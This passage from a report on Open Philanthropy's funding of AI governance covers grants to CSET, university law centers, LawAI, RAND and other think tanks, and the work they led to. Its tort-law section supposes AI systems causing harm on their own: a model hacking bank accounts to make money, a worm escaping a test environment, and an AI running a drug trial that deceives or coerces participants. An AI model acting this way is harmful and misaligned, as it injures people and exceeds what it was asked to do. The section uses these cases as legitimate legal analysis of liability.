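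CSET's clearest connections to government action concern trade and investment with China, not the rules for American companies building or selling AI at home. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), Toner said that the center worked closely with the Biden administration when it was considering controls on outbound investment. CSET asked officials how they would implement the controls and whether they had the information to do so. If that was all it did, CSET was more likely to improve the controls than to hasten them. But several former CSET staff shaped AI policy from inside the government, and nobody can separate their effect on the demand for regulation from ChatGPT's. Open Philanthropy's view had changed too, since by 2023 Muehlhauser was publishing policy ideas for the US government to consider.

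Open Philanthropy's staff had written that Matheny was a substantial part of the case for the grant, and that if he left they would "need to reconsider our support". On 8 March 2021, CSET announced that he was joining the Biden administration. According to Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021), he would coordinate technology policy at the National Security Council and hold a senior post at the White House science office. He later became president of RAND. Murdick replaced him at CSET, first as interim director and then permanently.

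Open Philanthropy gave CSET more money both before and after the change.

| Award | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019, to launch the center | $55,000,000 | Five years |
| January 2021, general support | $8,000,000 | Not stated |
| August 2021, general support | $38,920,000 | Three years |
| Total | $101,920,000 | |

In its entry for January 2021, Open Philanthropy still introduces Matheny as CSET's leader. In its entry for the grant that August, it says only that the money adds to the original support, particularly for work on security and AI, and does not mention his departure or name his successor. The size of the grant shows that Open Philanthropy's staff decided to keep supporting CSET, but outsiders cannot tell what they reconsidered or why they were satisfied. They may have come to trust Murdick, whom they had praised in 2019 as part of an impressive founding team.

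Founders Pledge, which guides entrepreneurs' giving, had also depended on Matheny in its case for CSET. Its *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gave CSET's organizational strength, especially Matheny's abilities, as the main reason for recommending it. The recommendation was hardly an independent check, because Founders Pledge relied on research by current and former Open Philanthropy staff. Founders Pledge also disclosed that Open Philanthropy had made it several unrelated grants.

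CSET gave slightly different figures for the later funding. It announced that Open Philanthropy had completed agreements with Georgetown to increase its grant by $42 million, which would raise total funding to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. That total is consistent with the three public awards, which add up to $101.92 million. It must include the $8 million from January 2021 or money from other donors, because the $55 million and the $42 million add up to only $97 million.

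The $42 million figure is harder to match, since it is $3.08 million more than the August 2021 award. Good Ventures' entry, *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*, also gives $38.92 million, so the lower figure is not an error in one database. CSET wrote of "agreements" in the plural, so the difference may be a smaller award that neither database lists, but that is a guess. From 2019 through 2025, the public awards average about $14.6 million a year.

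The last reservation was that new organizations run into unexpected problems, but CSET grew quickly. Georgetown had planned for about 20 researchers, and by the August 2021 grant the center had more than 50 full-time staff. CSET counted 63 in 2023. Murdick said in The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025* that the first funding was "basically a risk" and that the new money validated the work. He valued the freedom to pursue important problems without promising a funder short-term results, a promise that a project grant would have required.

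That freedom came from a single donor's money, and replacing that money became the center's most visible difficulty. In late 2024, a year before the money was due to run out, CSET (2024) asked readers for donations and said that good analysis of technology policy needs sustainable funding.

### What officials did with the work

CSET had produced more than 120 reports by the time of the August 2021 grant, and more than 70 Georgetown students had worked on them. In 2023 it published over 50 reports, gave over 300 briefings and testified eight times. In 2024 it counted 93 publications, 20 events and 200 briefings. These numbers measure effort, and some are generous. For example, the 2023 total of more than 600 "engagements with decision-makers" seems to include over 300 media interviews and quotations.

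Citations are better evidence that officials read the work. In 2021 CSET listed the White House, the National Security Commission on AI, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the Congressional Research Service among the bodies that had cited it in reports. The Commission's citations are probably weaker evidence than the others, because Matheny was a member. A citation shows only that an author found a fact or argument useful, perhaps to support a conclusion already reached.

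CSET's role in the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, published in early 2020, is partly documented. CSET researchers took part in workshops while the Defense Department was drafting the principles, and the supporting documentation lists two people from CSET as consultants. One principle calls for responsible use of AI, and another stresses reliability, safety and security, which is close to Danzig's concern. CSET gave Founders Pledge the case as an example of its influence. Founders Pledge could not find any in-depth analysis of CSET's role or of the principles' value, so it treated the case mainly as evidence of the center's reputation. The case does not show that the principles would have been different without CSET.

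CSET has a stronger record on its aim of preparing people for government. By 2021, former staff were working at the National Security Council, at the White House science office and in Congress. CSET contributed more to some of these careers than to others. Matheny had been a senior intelligence official before he founded the center, so his White House appointment can hardly be credited to CSET.

Buchanan's case is more mixed. He became a White House adviser on AI and worked on the early moves toward chip export controls. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* (2026), he said he began exploring AI in 2014 or 2015 and became convinced between 2018 and 2020 that computing power was central to AI's importance in international affairs. CSET may have helped convince him, but his interest in AI predated the center.

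Khan offers the clearest support for the idea. He studied semiconductors at CSET, then used that knowledge at the National Security Council and the Commerce Department. He said that officials at the Council are busy with emergencies and cannot work out a policy agenda from scratch. An official also needs independent knowledge to judge what companies with different interests say. Khan is describing his own career, so he is not neutral, but his explanation is specific and plausible.

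The movement of staff into government has also brought criticism. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that Matheny brought Buchanan from CSET into the White House and asked him to help write AI policy. He did so under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and other institutions. The newspaper reported that some people saw a conflict of interest, because a major investor in Anthropic had funded CSET and the staff Matheny hired went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported.

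The investor, Dustin Moskovitz, put money into Anthropic in 2021. The founding grant came two years earlier, so a wish to help the company cannot have motivated it. The objection has more force for the August 2021 grant, which came in the same year as the investment. The hiring documents are good evidence that CSET people shaped policy, but not that either man acted in Anthropic's interest. A preference for similar policies could come from similar views about AI.

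The evidence for CSET's more recent influence comes mostly from CSET itself. Its researchers examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military to find out which companies were supplying it. The Wall Street Journal covered the report as an exclusive in 2025, and John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, gave the keynote at a conference based partly on it. CSET says that the report "informed congressional oversight efforts" on exports of advanced chips to China. It also says that its biotechnology team directly informed executive branch policy and the final recommendations of a national commission. The keynote is on the public record and shows that an important congressman valued the work. For the other claims, CSET does not identify a decision or a passage that its research changed.

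Toner testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in June 2019, a House Judiciary subcommittee in May 2025 and the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026. In July 2025, Hannas testified before a Senate committee about Chinese technology transfer. These appearances are easy to verify, but because committees choose their witnesses, an invitation is more a sign of standing in Washington than of any effect on a bill.

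CSET is well regarded. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, named it think tank of the year in 2022, and its host, Jordan Schneider, credits CSET with raising the standard of debate. Toner believes that other think tanks have adopted CSET's methods, and pointed to RAND's large effort on technology and security and to translations and data graphics at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. If they did copy CSET, that might be one of the founding grant's larger effects, because it would outlast the center. But her evidence is slight. Other think tanks had their own reasons to take up AI after 2019, and Open Philanthropy was also paying for some of RAND's work.

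It is also unclear whether CSET has made officials worry less about superiority and more about accidents, as Open Philanthropy had hoped. The center has written steadily about safety, including a series that explains its main concepts and a paper on the growing harm from malfunctions in AI systems. But much of its recent work is about competition. Its first spring symposium, in 2025, was titled *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*, and some of its analysts warn that China's varied approaches to advanced AI could threaten American leadership.

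### New leadership and other donors since 2025

Murdick left the directorship in 2025, and Helen Toner was appointed interim executive director on 2 September (CSET, *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, 2025). She had been at the center since its founding and had also served on OpenAI's board. She was still interim director when she testified in April 2026, but by August CSET's *Helen Toner* listed her as executive director. Cara LaPointe, who had led strategic assessment for the Department of the Navy, became director of analysis in the fall of 2025.

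Toner used the change to review the center's strategy and set four priorities for 2026: the American and Chinese technology sectors, responsible use of AI in national security, a data project called ATLAS that tracks scientific research, and the security and governance of the most advanced AI. CSET described the last as an expansion, and it is the closest of the four to Open Philanthropy's original reason for the grant.

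On the public record, the center's money now comes from other donors. Open Philanthropy is the only donor above $10 million on CSET's cumulative list, but it is not listed among the 2025 donors. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, and Craig Falls each gave at least $1 million that year. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and the Hewlett, Smith Richardson and NobleReach foundations each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Apple, the chipmaker Nvidia and the defense contractor Leidos gave less, as did Danzig, whose argument was behind the founding grant.

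Coefficient Giving's absence from the list is weak evidence about whether it will fund CSET again, because a donor can be missing while the center is still spending its earlier money, and CSET expected Open Philanthropy's grants to last through 2025. The dollar ranges on the list are too wide to give a total for 2025. Their low ends add up to about $2.4 million, about one-sixth of the $14.6 million a year that Open Philanthropy's awards had averaged.

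CSET's staff is somewhat smaller than it was at its height. In late July 2026, its *Our Team* page listed 49 people, not counting seven non-resident fellows or affiliates, compared with 63 full-time staff in 2023. The page does not show who works full time.

Wider funding makes CSET less dependent on one couple's fortune and one grantmaker's theory of AI risk, but it brings in companies with a direct interest in the subjects CSET studies. Nvidia sells the chips whose export the center analyzes, and Google develops the kind of advanced AI that CSET now wants to study more. The six-member advisory board that CSET created in October 2025 includes Joel Meyer, who runs Anthropic's business with civilian federal agencies. The center says that policymakers' questions and its own staff determine its research agenda, and it requires employees to declare outside interests in an internal register. Nvidia's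 gift in 2025 was under $15,000, too little to buy much influence over a center of this size. Google.org's was at least $1 million, and CSET will find it harder to turn down donors of that size if Coefficient Giving does not resume its funding.

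## Other university centers and legal scholars, 2017 to 2026

Open Philanthropy had paid for AI governance research at universities before it backed CSET, usually by funding one professor who would hire a few people. In 2017 it recommended two gifts totaling $299,320 to Yale for research on the global politics of advanced AI, led by Allan Dafoe, an assistant professor of political science. The money covered two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences. It also covered Dafoe's salary, relocation and health insurance for the part of the research he planned to do at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The following year Open Philanthropy sent the next gift, £323,646 (about $430,000), directly to Oxford, and the project moved there with Dafoe.

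According to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, UCLA's law school received $1,536,222 in May 2017 so that two professors, Edward Parson and Richard Re, could hire two fellows for three years to do research and publish papers. Open Philanthropy's *UCLA — Climate Engineering Governance* (2017) shows that its grantmakers had recommended $776,095 two months earlier for Parson's work on rules for deliberately altering the climate, with almost the same plan to hire fellows for three years.

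Muehlhauser also listed grants in 2016 to George Mason University, for work by the economist Robin Hanson, and in 2020 to MIT and to Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. His list does not include UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity.

The grants after 2020 were mostly smaller. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Policy Fellowship (2021)* describes a fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy but does not give the number of fellows. Longterm Wiki's *University of Pennsylvania — AI Governance Roundtables* preserves the grant entry for two years of meetings, led by Peter Conti-Brown, on possible lessons from financial regulation for AI governance. Open Philanthropy also supported Yan Zhang at San José State and paid for legal research by Gabriel Weil at Touro. Neither grant is on Muehlhauser's list, which runs to 2020, so both probably came later.

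| University | Award | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 2017 | $299,320 | Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI |
| UCLA School of Law | May 2017 | $1,536,222 | Two fellows, research and meetings |
| Georgetown | December 2021 | $246,564 | Fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy |
| Georgetown | 2022 | $239,061 | The same fellowship, renewed |
| Pennsylvania | September 2023 | $110,000 | Roundtables on lessons from financial regulation |
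| San José State | After 2020 | $39,000 | Research on AI forecasting and governance |
| Touro | After 2020 | $19,783 | Legal research on AI governance |

These seven awards come to about $2.5 million, roughly a fortieth of what CSET received.

### What legal work is meant to add

Open Philanthropy lists law as one of six subjects in its *Request for proposals*, a public call for governance projects. It asks for research on liability and antitrust, concrete legal tools that could carry out broad policy ideas, and help with sound drafting.

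Liability rules decide who pays when an AI system hurts someone, and a company that expects to pay may take more care beforehand. Under antitrust law, developers who agree with their rivals to slow down could be accused of colluding. Finding legal tools mostly means finding the authority to use them. For example, before an agency can demand a developer's test results, someone has to find a statute that allows it or write a new one. A careless definition can make a rule cover the wrong companies, and a court may strike down a rule with a weak legal basis.

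Some of this work avoids the problem that held back Muehlhauser's advocacy grants, because knowing what an agency may lawfully do is useful whether or not the agency should do it. Drafting avoids the problem less well, because a bad rule is harder to overturn when it is well written. A funder who pays for good drafting therefore still has to care which rules the lawyers work on.

### The Institute for Law & AI

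Christoph Winter founded the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) as the Legal Priorities Project after discussions in 2019. Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project* dates the name change to 2023 or 2024. Under the old name it also worked on biosecurity. Open Philanthropy gave it $170,000 in general support and $75,000 for a summer research fellowship in law and AI. Good Ventures' *Legal Priorities Project — Litigation Research* lists a further $34,000, awarded in February 2023, for a study of lawsuits in South Asia that might advance animal rights, pandemic prevention and AI safety.

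The three grants total $279,000. Longterm Wiki lists the organization's revenue as $1.1 million in 2022 and $7.85 million in 2024, so most of that growth must have come from other donors or from grants beyond these three. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) thanks foundations and individuals in its finance pages but does not name them. It reports that the organization spent $5.1 million that year and grew from 20 to 28 staff.

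LawAI has one team for American law, one for European law and one for problems that courts and legislatures have not yet addressed. The third team's main idea is *law-following AI*, which means designing AI agents to refuse illegal actions. The American team studies, among other things, what powers regulators already have and how the government could bring in technical experts quickly during an AI-related security crisis. LawAI calls its general approach "radical optionality", meaning measures that keep choices open while nobody knows how AI will develop. This is close to the goal weeatquince proposed to Muehlhauser in 2021, of equipping officials to make good decisions later.

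LawAI's clearest link to an official text is Winter's work as a legal adviser to the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI, while it prepared the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice published in July 2025. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Winter's formal role is stronger evidence of influence than a citation or a briefing, though LawAI's account doesn't identify a provision that he changed.

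The American evidence is thinner. In April 2025 LawAI sent comments on a California working group's draft report on frontier AI, recommending changes to the definitions and to the parts on whistleblowers, liability and insurance. LawAI was satisfied with the final report in June, but other commenters may have wanted the same changes.

That summer Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. LawAI concluded in a published analysis that the proposal raised serious problems under the Byrd Rule, which keeps unrelated matters out of budget bills. It also briefed congressional staff, and its memos circulated widely. But the moratorium failed in a Senate vote, not because of a Byrd Rule objection, so the analysis was at most one of several reasons it failed. In November LawAI criticized the legal basis of a leaked executive order against state AI laws, and President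 Trump later signed an order anyway. LawAI says it drafts model legislation for state and federal legislatures, but it does not cite an enacted American statute that used its text.

Founders Pledge recommends LawAI to its donors because lawmakers need legal expertise to write clear AI rules that can withstand a court challenge. It also considers the careers of people LawAI has trained. Two former LawAI research scholars started at the European AI Office in 2025, and two more accepted offers for 2026. Winter has described the office as badly understaffed, so a few trained lawyers may help it more than another set of comments would.

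### What negligence law can do about AI harm

Open Philanthropy's call includes one legal article among its examples of research it would fund, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung. Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches at Yale Law School. Van der Merwe and Anderljung were at GovAI, a grantee that grew out of Dafoe's work at Oxford, and GovAI lists the article among its research.

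Tort law lets people sue whoever has injured them, and state judges have developed most of it in the United States. Under its most general rule, negligence, a company owes reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, and it must pay if its carelessness causes physical injury or property damage. This rule already applies to AI developers without new legislation.

Courts consider earlier cases and expert opinion when deciding what care was reasonable. They often treat a breach of a safety statute, or of the industry's own standards, as strong evidence of negligence, so a voluntary practice can acquire legal force. If most developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release, a developer that skips the test will have a harder time defending itself in court. Many of the practices that experts endorsed in GovAI's 2023 survey could become binding in this way, provided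 companies adopt them first.

The article describes three cases in which a developer could plausibly be liable under existing law:

- Researchers prompt a new model to write a computer worm, which escapes their test environment and damages millions of machines.
- A user tells a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended.
- A company releases a model without checking how it could be misused or adding effective safeguards, and a criminal uses it to build a worm he couldn't have built otherwise.

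Of these suits, those over a third party's misuse of AI are the hardest to win. Courts tend to excuse a defendant when a third party's misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies have publicly acknowledged that their models could be misused, which makes that defense harder to use. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such suits would be bad for society. States have disagreed on this question for guns and may do so for AI.

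The law sometimes imposes *strict liability*, which makes a defendant pay even if it took all reasonable care. Keeping wild animals is the classic example. Developing powerful AI might also qualify as an abnormally dangerous activity, but judges are slow to add to that category. Some states may also treat AI systems as products, which would bring in stricter rules, but most courts that have considered the question do not treat software alone as a product.

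Negligence law has several weaknesses. A victim whose bank password is stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved, and harms such as election interference don't easily fit a body of law built around injury and property. Most suits settle, so courts set few precedents and set them slowly. A company also cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion takes a 0.1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can expect to pay at most 0.1% of $10 billion, or $10 million, so the threat of a lawsuit makes it account for only 1% of the risk it creates.

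Negligence liability can also discourage a company from investigating its model's dangers, because the investigation creates documents that a plaintiff can use against it. A legislature could require these investigations or make them count as evidence of care. For reasons like these, van der Merwe and colleagues treat tort law as a supplement to regulation and would choose regulation if they could have only one.

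In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) reverses that order. He argues that the basic problem is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them, and that liability corrects this more directly than rules written by agencies that know less than the companies do. He favors strict liability because a negligence standard requires only established precautions, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe.

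Because a company can pay only so much, he proposes making it pay punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives or coerces people into taking part. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

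The extra award is 200 times the ordinary damages, and Weil admits that courts resist such multiples and usually require malice or recklessness. The developer's expected payment is the full $2 billion only if a near miss is certain to happen and reach a court. If the chance is one in four, the expected payment is $500 million. Weil concedes more generally that his scheme works badly if smaller accidents are unlikely to precede catastrophes. He proposes that legislatures require liability insurance so that a developer starts paying when it deploys a risky system, not years later.

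Negligence still seems the better starting point, since it is already the law and doesn't require a jury to estimate damages for a catastrophe that never happened. But Weil is right that it gives companies little reason to invent new precautions. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, defends negligence against the alternatives. He proposes that when a model behaves much as a criminal would, a court should let the case go to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. He is also more critical of the limits than the 2024 article was. Society depends on developers to discover the dangers of their own models, and he thinks liability gives them reason not to investigate or disclose those dangers, so he calls regulation in advance of harm "urgently required".

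By then, courts had begun to hear the first large group of lawsuits over the kind of models that power chatbots. Several legislatures were also rewriting liability rules, mostly to address harms such as suicides allegedly induced by chatbots. These lawsuits have little to do with the catastrophes that concern the funder, but they will shape the law that later applies to an escaped worm.

### Universities as hosts

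This debate is a fair argument for funding law professors. Weil received a grant of $19,783 and disagreed with a GovAI article that the funder had held up as a model. That amount would cover an average LawAI employee for about seven weeks at LawAI's 2025 staff costs. A professor can cost so little because a university already pays the salary and will keep paying it after the grant ends. A professor also has less reason than the head of a small nonprofit to worry about the next grant.

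Professors set their own pace, however. Weil had published his proposals by the summer of 2024, but his full article on strict liability and punitive damages is not due in the Oregon Law Review until 2027. Ramakrishnan's long article came out two years after his short one. Both men avoided most of the delay by writing for Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, which probably reached more congressional staff than a law review would. But professors get more academic credit for long articles, and more for a new doctrine than for a memo on how a bill should define a term. LawAI could produce memos on the moratorium within weeks because writing them is its staff's job.

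Universities also hire slowly and commonly keep part of a grant for overhead, though the public entries do not show how much these universities kept. In its call, Open Philanthropy still prefers researchers at established institutions, because a think tank or academic lab can help plan and publicize the work.

Few of the university projects clearly became permanent. Dafoe's did, but it moved from Yale to Oxford and then left Oxford when GovAI became a separate nonprofit. UCLA's fellows had funding for three years, and Muehlhauser's list shows no renewal by the end of 2020. Georgetown's fellowship got a second grant of nearly the same size a year after the first. LawAI has grown the most and belongs to no university, although Winter teaches at Cambridge.

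More recent grants went to both academic centers and outside organizations. Open Philanthropy gave $846,265 to the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which builds up AI law as an academic field. Good Ventures' *Hebrew University of Jerusalem — Governance of AI Lab* records a $2,725,000 grant to a lab in Israel, led by Noam Kolt, for research on AI governance and "legal alignment". That grant is almost as large as those to UCLA, Pennsylvania, Touro, Vista and the Legal Priorities Project combined, and it again depends on one scholar staying at his university.

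## Established Washington think tanks or new organizations

Washington think tanks exist to advise officials, and Open Philanthropy has funded their work on advanced technology since 2017. A funder can support an established institution or help start a new one. RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) already have contacts, reputations and staff, but AI is one of many subjects they cover, and their senior people have other sponsors to satisfy. A new organization can put its whole staff on AI and change direction quickly, but it has no track record, and if one donor pays most of its costs, it may not outlast that donor's interest. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) was a compromise, a new center within Georgetown University.

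### Small trials at CNAS, CSIS and Carnegie

When Open Philanthropy approached an established think tank, it usually began by funding a single scholar or a small trial. Its August 2017 grant to CNAS let Richard Danzig write *Technology Roulette*. Open Philanthropy renewed the grant the next year so he could present its argument to American officials and national security leaders abroad. In 2020 it gave CNAS a planning grant, to work out possible projects, and a grant for Paul Scharre, who studies AI and security.

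| Institution | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2020 | $24,350 | Planning possible projects on AI governance |
| CNAS | 2020 | $116,744 | Scharre's projects on AI and security |
| CNAS | September 2021 | $101,187 | Working group on military AI, 18 months |
| CNAS | July 2022 | $5,149,398 | AI policy and governance, three years |
| CNAS | After July 2022 | $8,324,325 | Renewal of the same work, three years |
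| Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) | September 2020 | $118,307 | Planning projects on AI accidents and technology competition |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | March 2022 | $597,717 | Matt Sheehan's research on international AI governance, two years |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | April 2025 | $443,732 | Further research led by Sheehan, two years |

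Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* records a grant made five years after Danzig's first and more than 40 times as large as any of the three before it in the table. By then Open Philanthropy had seen how CNAS handled several small projects. CSIS also got a planning grant, on a subject close to Danzig's, but it seems to have led to no further AI grant. Small trial grants are an inexpensive way for a funder to learn something about an institution's interest and ability.

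One of the small CNAS grants shows the advantage of an established name. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI*, it paid for technical and policy experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe to look for confidence-building measures, which are steps that make states less likely to miscalculate and fight. An unknown group would have struggled to convene those experts. It must have been hard even for CNAS, since Russia invaded Ukraine about five months after the award.

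Funding a well-known think tank does not secure its endorsement of a policy. CNAS does not take institutional positions, so Scharre spoke for himself when he later argued that the government should license advanced AI. The grants to Carnegie likewise supported one named scholar's project. Open Philanthropy also had a personal tie to Carnegie through Holden Karnofsky, who moved there as a visiting scholar to study which AI abilities might raise the risk of catastrophe and how to catch early signs of them. He wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that his work no longer involved much grantmaking.

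### The Wilson Center's courses for staff

The Wilson Center mainly offered teaching. Its first AI grant, $400,000 over two years in 2018, paid for a series of detailed policy seminars. Open Philanthropy hoped they would inform debate in Washington and "identify and empower influential experts". The center received $368,440 in February 2020 to continue the seminars and another $496,540 in June to add more. After a pilot in 2021, it received $2,011,251 over two years for training meant to give congressional staff and other policymakers more access to technical expertise (Good Ventures, *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program (2022)*). The five grants total $3,567,445.

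The stated reasons changed slightly. Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (February 2020)* expressed the hope that the seminars would "raise the salience of AI policy" in Washington. In 2016 Karnofsky had feared that this kind of attention might bring on regulation too early. The June entry returned to the 2018 wording about informing discussion, so the February phrase is weak evidence of a change in aims. Still, seminars for officials raise a subject's profile whether or not the funder wants them to.

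According to the Wilson Center's *Artificial Intelligence Lab*, the course ran in two series, one for mid- to senior-level staff in Congress and the other for their counterparts in the executive branch. Participants could consult the 150 scholars the center hosted each year, and alumni could join private briefings and study trips. In the summer of 2024, some months after the last two-year grant should have ended, the center was inviting alumni to apply for advanced courses. A new organization could have hired good teachers, but it could hardly have offered the same access to scholars and continuing programs for alumni.

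### RAND and its president's discretion

RAND had received the couple's money before, on ordinary terms. Good Ventures gave it $103,000 toward a report for Vermont on legalizing marijuana, so the funders knew in advance what the money would produce and who would read it. In *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*, Open Philanthropy's staff reasoned that RAND would produce some report without the grant, but that the money would make it better.

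As RAND's president, Matheny usually decides how to spend the gifts for AI and emerging technology, and the grant entry then describes what he chose. When Open Philanthropy made the first of these gifts in April 2023, it cited his work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House, and wrote that RAND was well placed to use the money. It was backing Matheny personally, as it had when it funded the launch of CSET.

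| Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training program and research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same two, RAND's graduate school and a center on China |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training program and research fund |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Several initiatives |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
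| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |
| September 2025 | $10 million | Canary, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, three years |

The seven gifts to RAND total $42 million. Matheny could spend all but the last at his discretion. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* preserves a record of that last gift. According to Open Philanthropy, Matheny also had discretion over a separate $14 million gift for biosecurity. With that gift included, RAND received slightly more than CSET did in its founding grant.

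Money without a fixed purpose is especially valuable to RAND because most of its revenue comes from US federal agencies, which commission research on questions they already have. According to RAND's *How We're Funded*, federal agencies supplied $334.2 million of its $469.7 million revenue in the 2025 fiscal year, or 71%. RAND says it uses philanthropy for questions "too big, too complex, or too new for our clients to address". In 2023 advanced AI was such a question for most agencies. With a fund he controlled, Matheny could assign people to it before anyone in government commissioned the work.

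The $6 million gift to the Technology and Security Policy Center equals only 1.3% of one year's revenue at RAND, so RAND as a whole would survive if Coefficient Giving withdrew, but its AI researchers are more vulnerable. RAND has since built a new Center on AI, Security, and Technology on the work of the policy center and a biosecurity center, and donors support much of the new center's research. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also gave about $1 million to the policy center in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*. The Audacious Project, which pools gifts from several donors, had already raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of RAND and METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR, which develops tests of what AI systems can do, expected to receive about $17 million of the total.

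This arrangement makes it hard for outsiders to judge what the money bought. For example, Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists the four uses of the $10.5 million but not how much went to each. Much also depends on Matheny's judgment and on his staying at RAND. RAND (2026) still quoted him as president in an announcement on 6 October. His outside ties drew questions early on. In September 2023 he joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that helps govern Anthropic, and left that December. RAND told Politico that it had reviewed the appointment for conflicts of interest and that he was a "financially disinterested trustee".

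RAND's access to Congress was evident from the first month. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that in April Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, had emailed outside contacts a plan for licensing advanced AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, stressed that it was "not a RAND report", and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he did so because the plan was unfinished, and that its rules stop any funder from influencing its conclusions. Alstott probably got a hearing partly because he worked at RAND, but the plan had not been through the review that gives a RAND report its authority. Funding an established institution may therefore produce faster work that has less of the institution's authority.

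### Three organizations that started small

Caleb Watney, who now runs Coefficient Giving's work on American AI policy, founded the Institute for Progress with Alec Stapp. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress — Policy Research*, dated October 2021, describes it as a new think tank that would do research and advocacy on immigration, science and other subjects the funder cared about. Unlike CNAS, the institute included advocacy in its work from the beginning. Open Philanthropy funded it from its innovation policy budget, not its AI budget.

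EA Forum's *Institute for Progress* gives the first grant as $1.6 million in July 2022. By that September it was $2,215,000, so Open Philanthropy evidently raised it while the institute was still new. The next award also grew, from $7.8 million in March 2023 to three grants totaling $9,341,660 over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress — General Support (2023)*. Other early donors included Patrick and John Collison, the Emergent Ventures program, Sam Bankman-Fried, and his FTX Future Fund, which gave $480,000. Bankman-Fried's companies went bankrupt in November 2022, so the institute lost two possible sources of further money in its first year. It survived, and Open Philanthropy's annual support more than doubled.

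The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) grew out of the AI governance work at Rethink Priorities, the think tank that ran the 2022 survey on policy goals, so it already had staff and a body of research when it took its own name. Its first grant under that name was for $3,011,895 in January 2024, according to Good Ventures. *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (April 2024)*, also from Good Ventures, records a further $828,049 for salaries, running costs and the development of its researchers. The two-year grant of April 2025 raised its support to about $5.8 million a year, twice the yearly value of CNAS's renewed grant for AI work. The grant entries don't identify any other donors to IAPS. It might have to close if it lost Open Philanthropy's money, whereas CNAS could continue its other programs.

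Remco Zwetsloot had the idea for the Horizon Institute for Public Service while working at CSET, where he ran a team that studied the AI workforce and helped hire staff. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), that he kept meeting people who understood the technology but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and few programs could train them. He had no experience running a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate a fellowship and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class.

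Horizon first gives its fellows about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how policy is made and how to write for officials. Fellows and possible hosts, such as a Senate office, a federal department or a think tank, then interview each other. If both agree, Horizon pays the fellow to work there full time for one or two years. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 and junior fellows $70,000. Zwetsloot said he kept pay near government levels so as not to attract people who would leave when the fellowship ended. The policy seems to have worked so far, since everyone who has completed the fellowship has stayed in policy or public service, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Some would have done so without Horizon, because it selects for people who want that career.

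Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million for general support in 2023, according to Granted AI. Other named foundations gave far less; the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, for example, gave $75,000. In 2024 the largest sums, $7.5 million and $3.4 million, came through National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, according to tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Both manage donor-advised funds, and the original donors are not named in the filings. RAND lists a donation from National Philanthropic Trust "as recommended by Coefficient Giving", so the trust's gift to Horizon may have had the same origin, though this is a guess. If it did, Horizon still depended heavily on the funder that incubated it.

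### The charge of a conflict of interest

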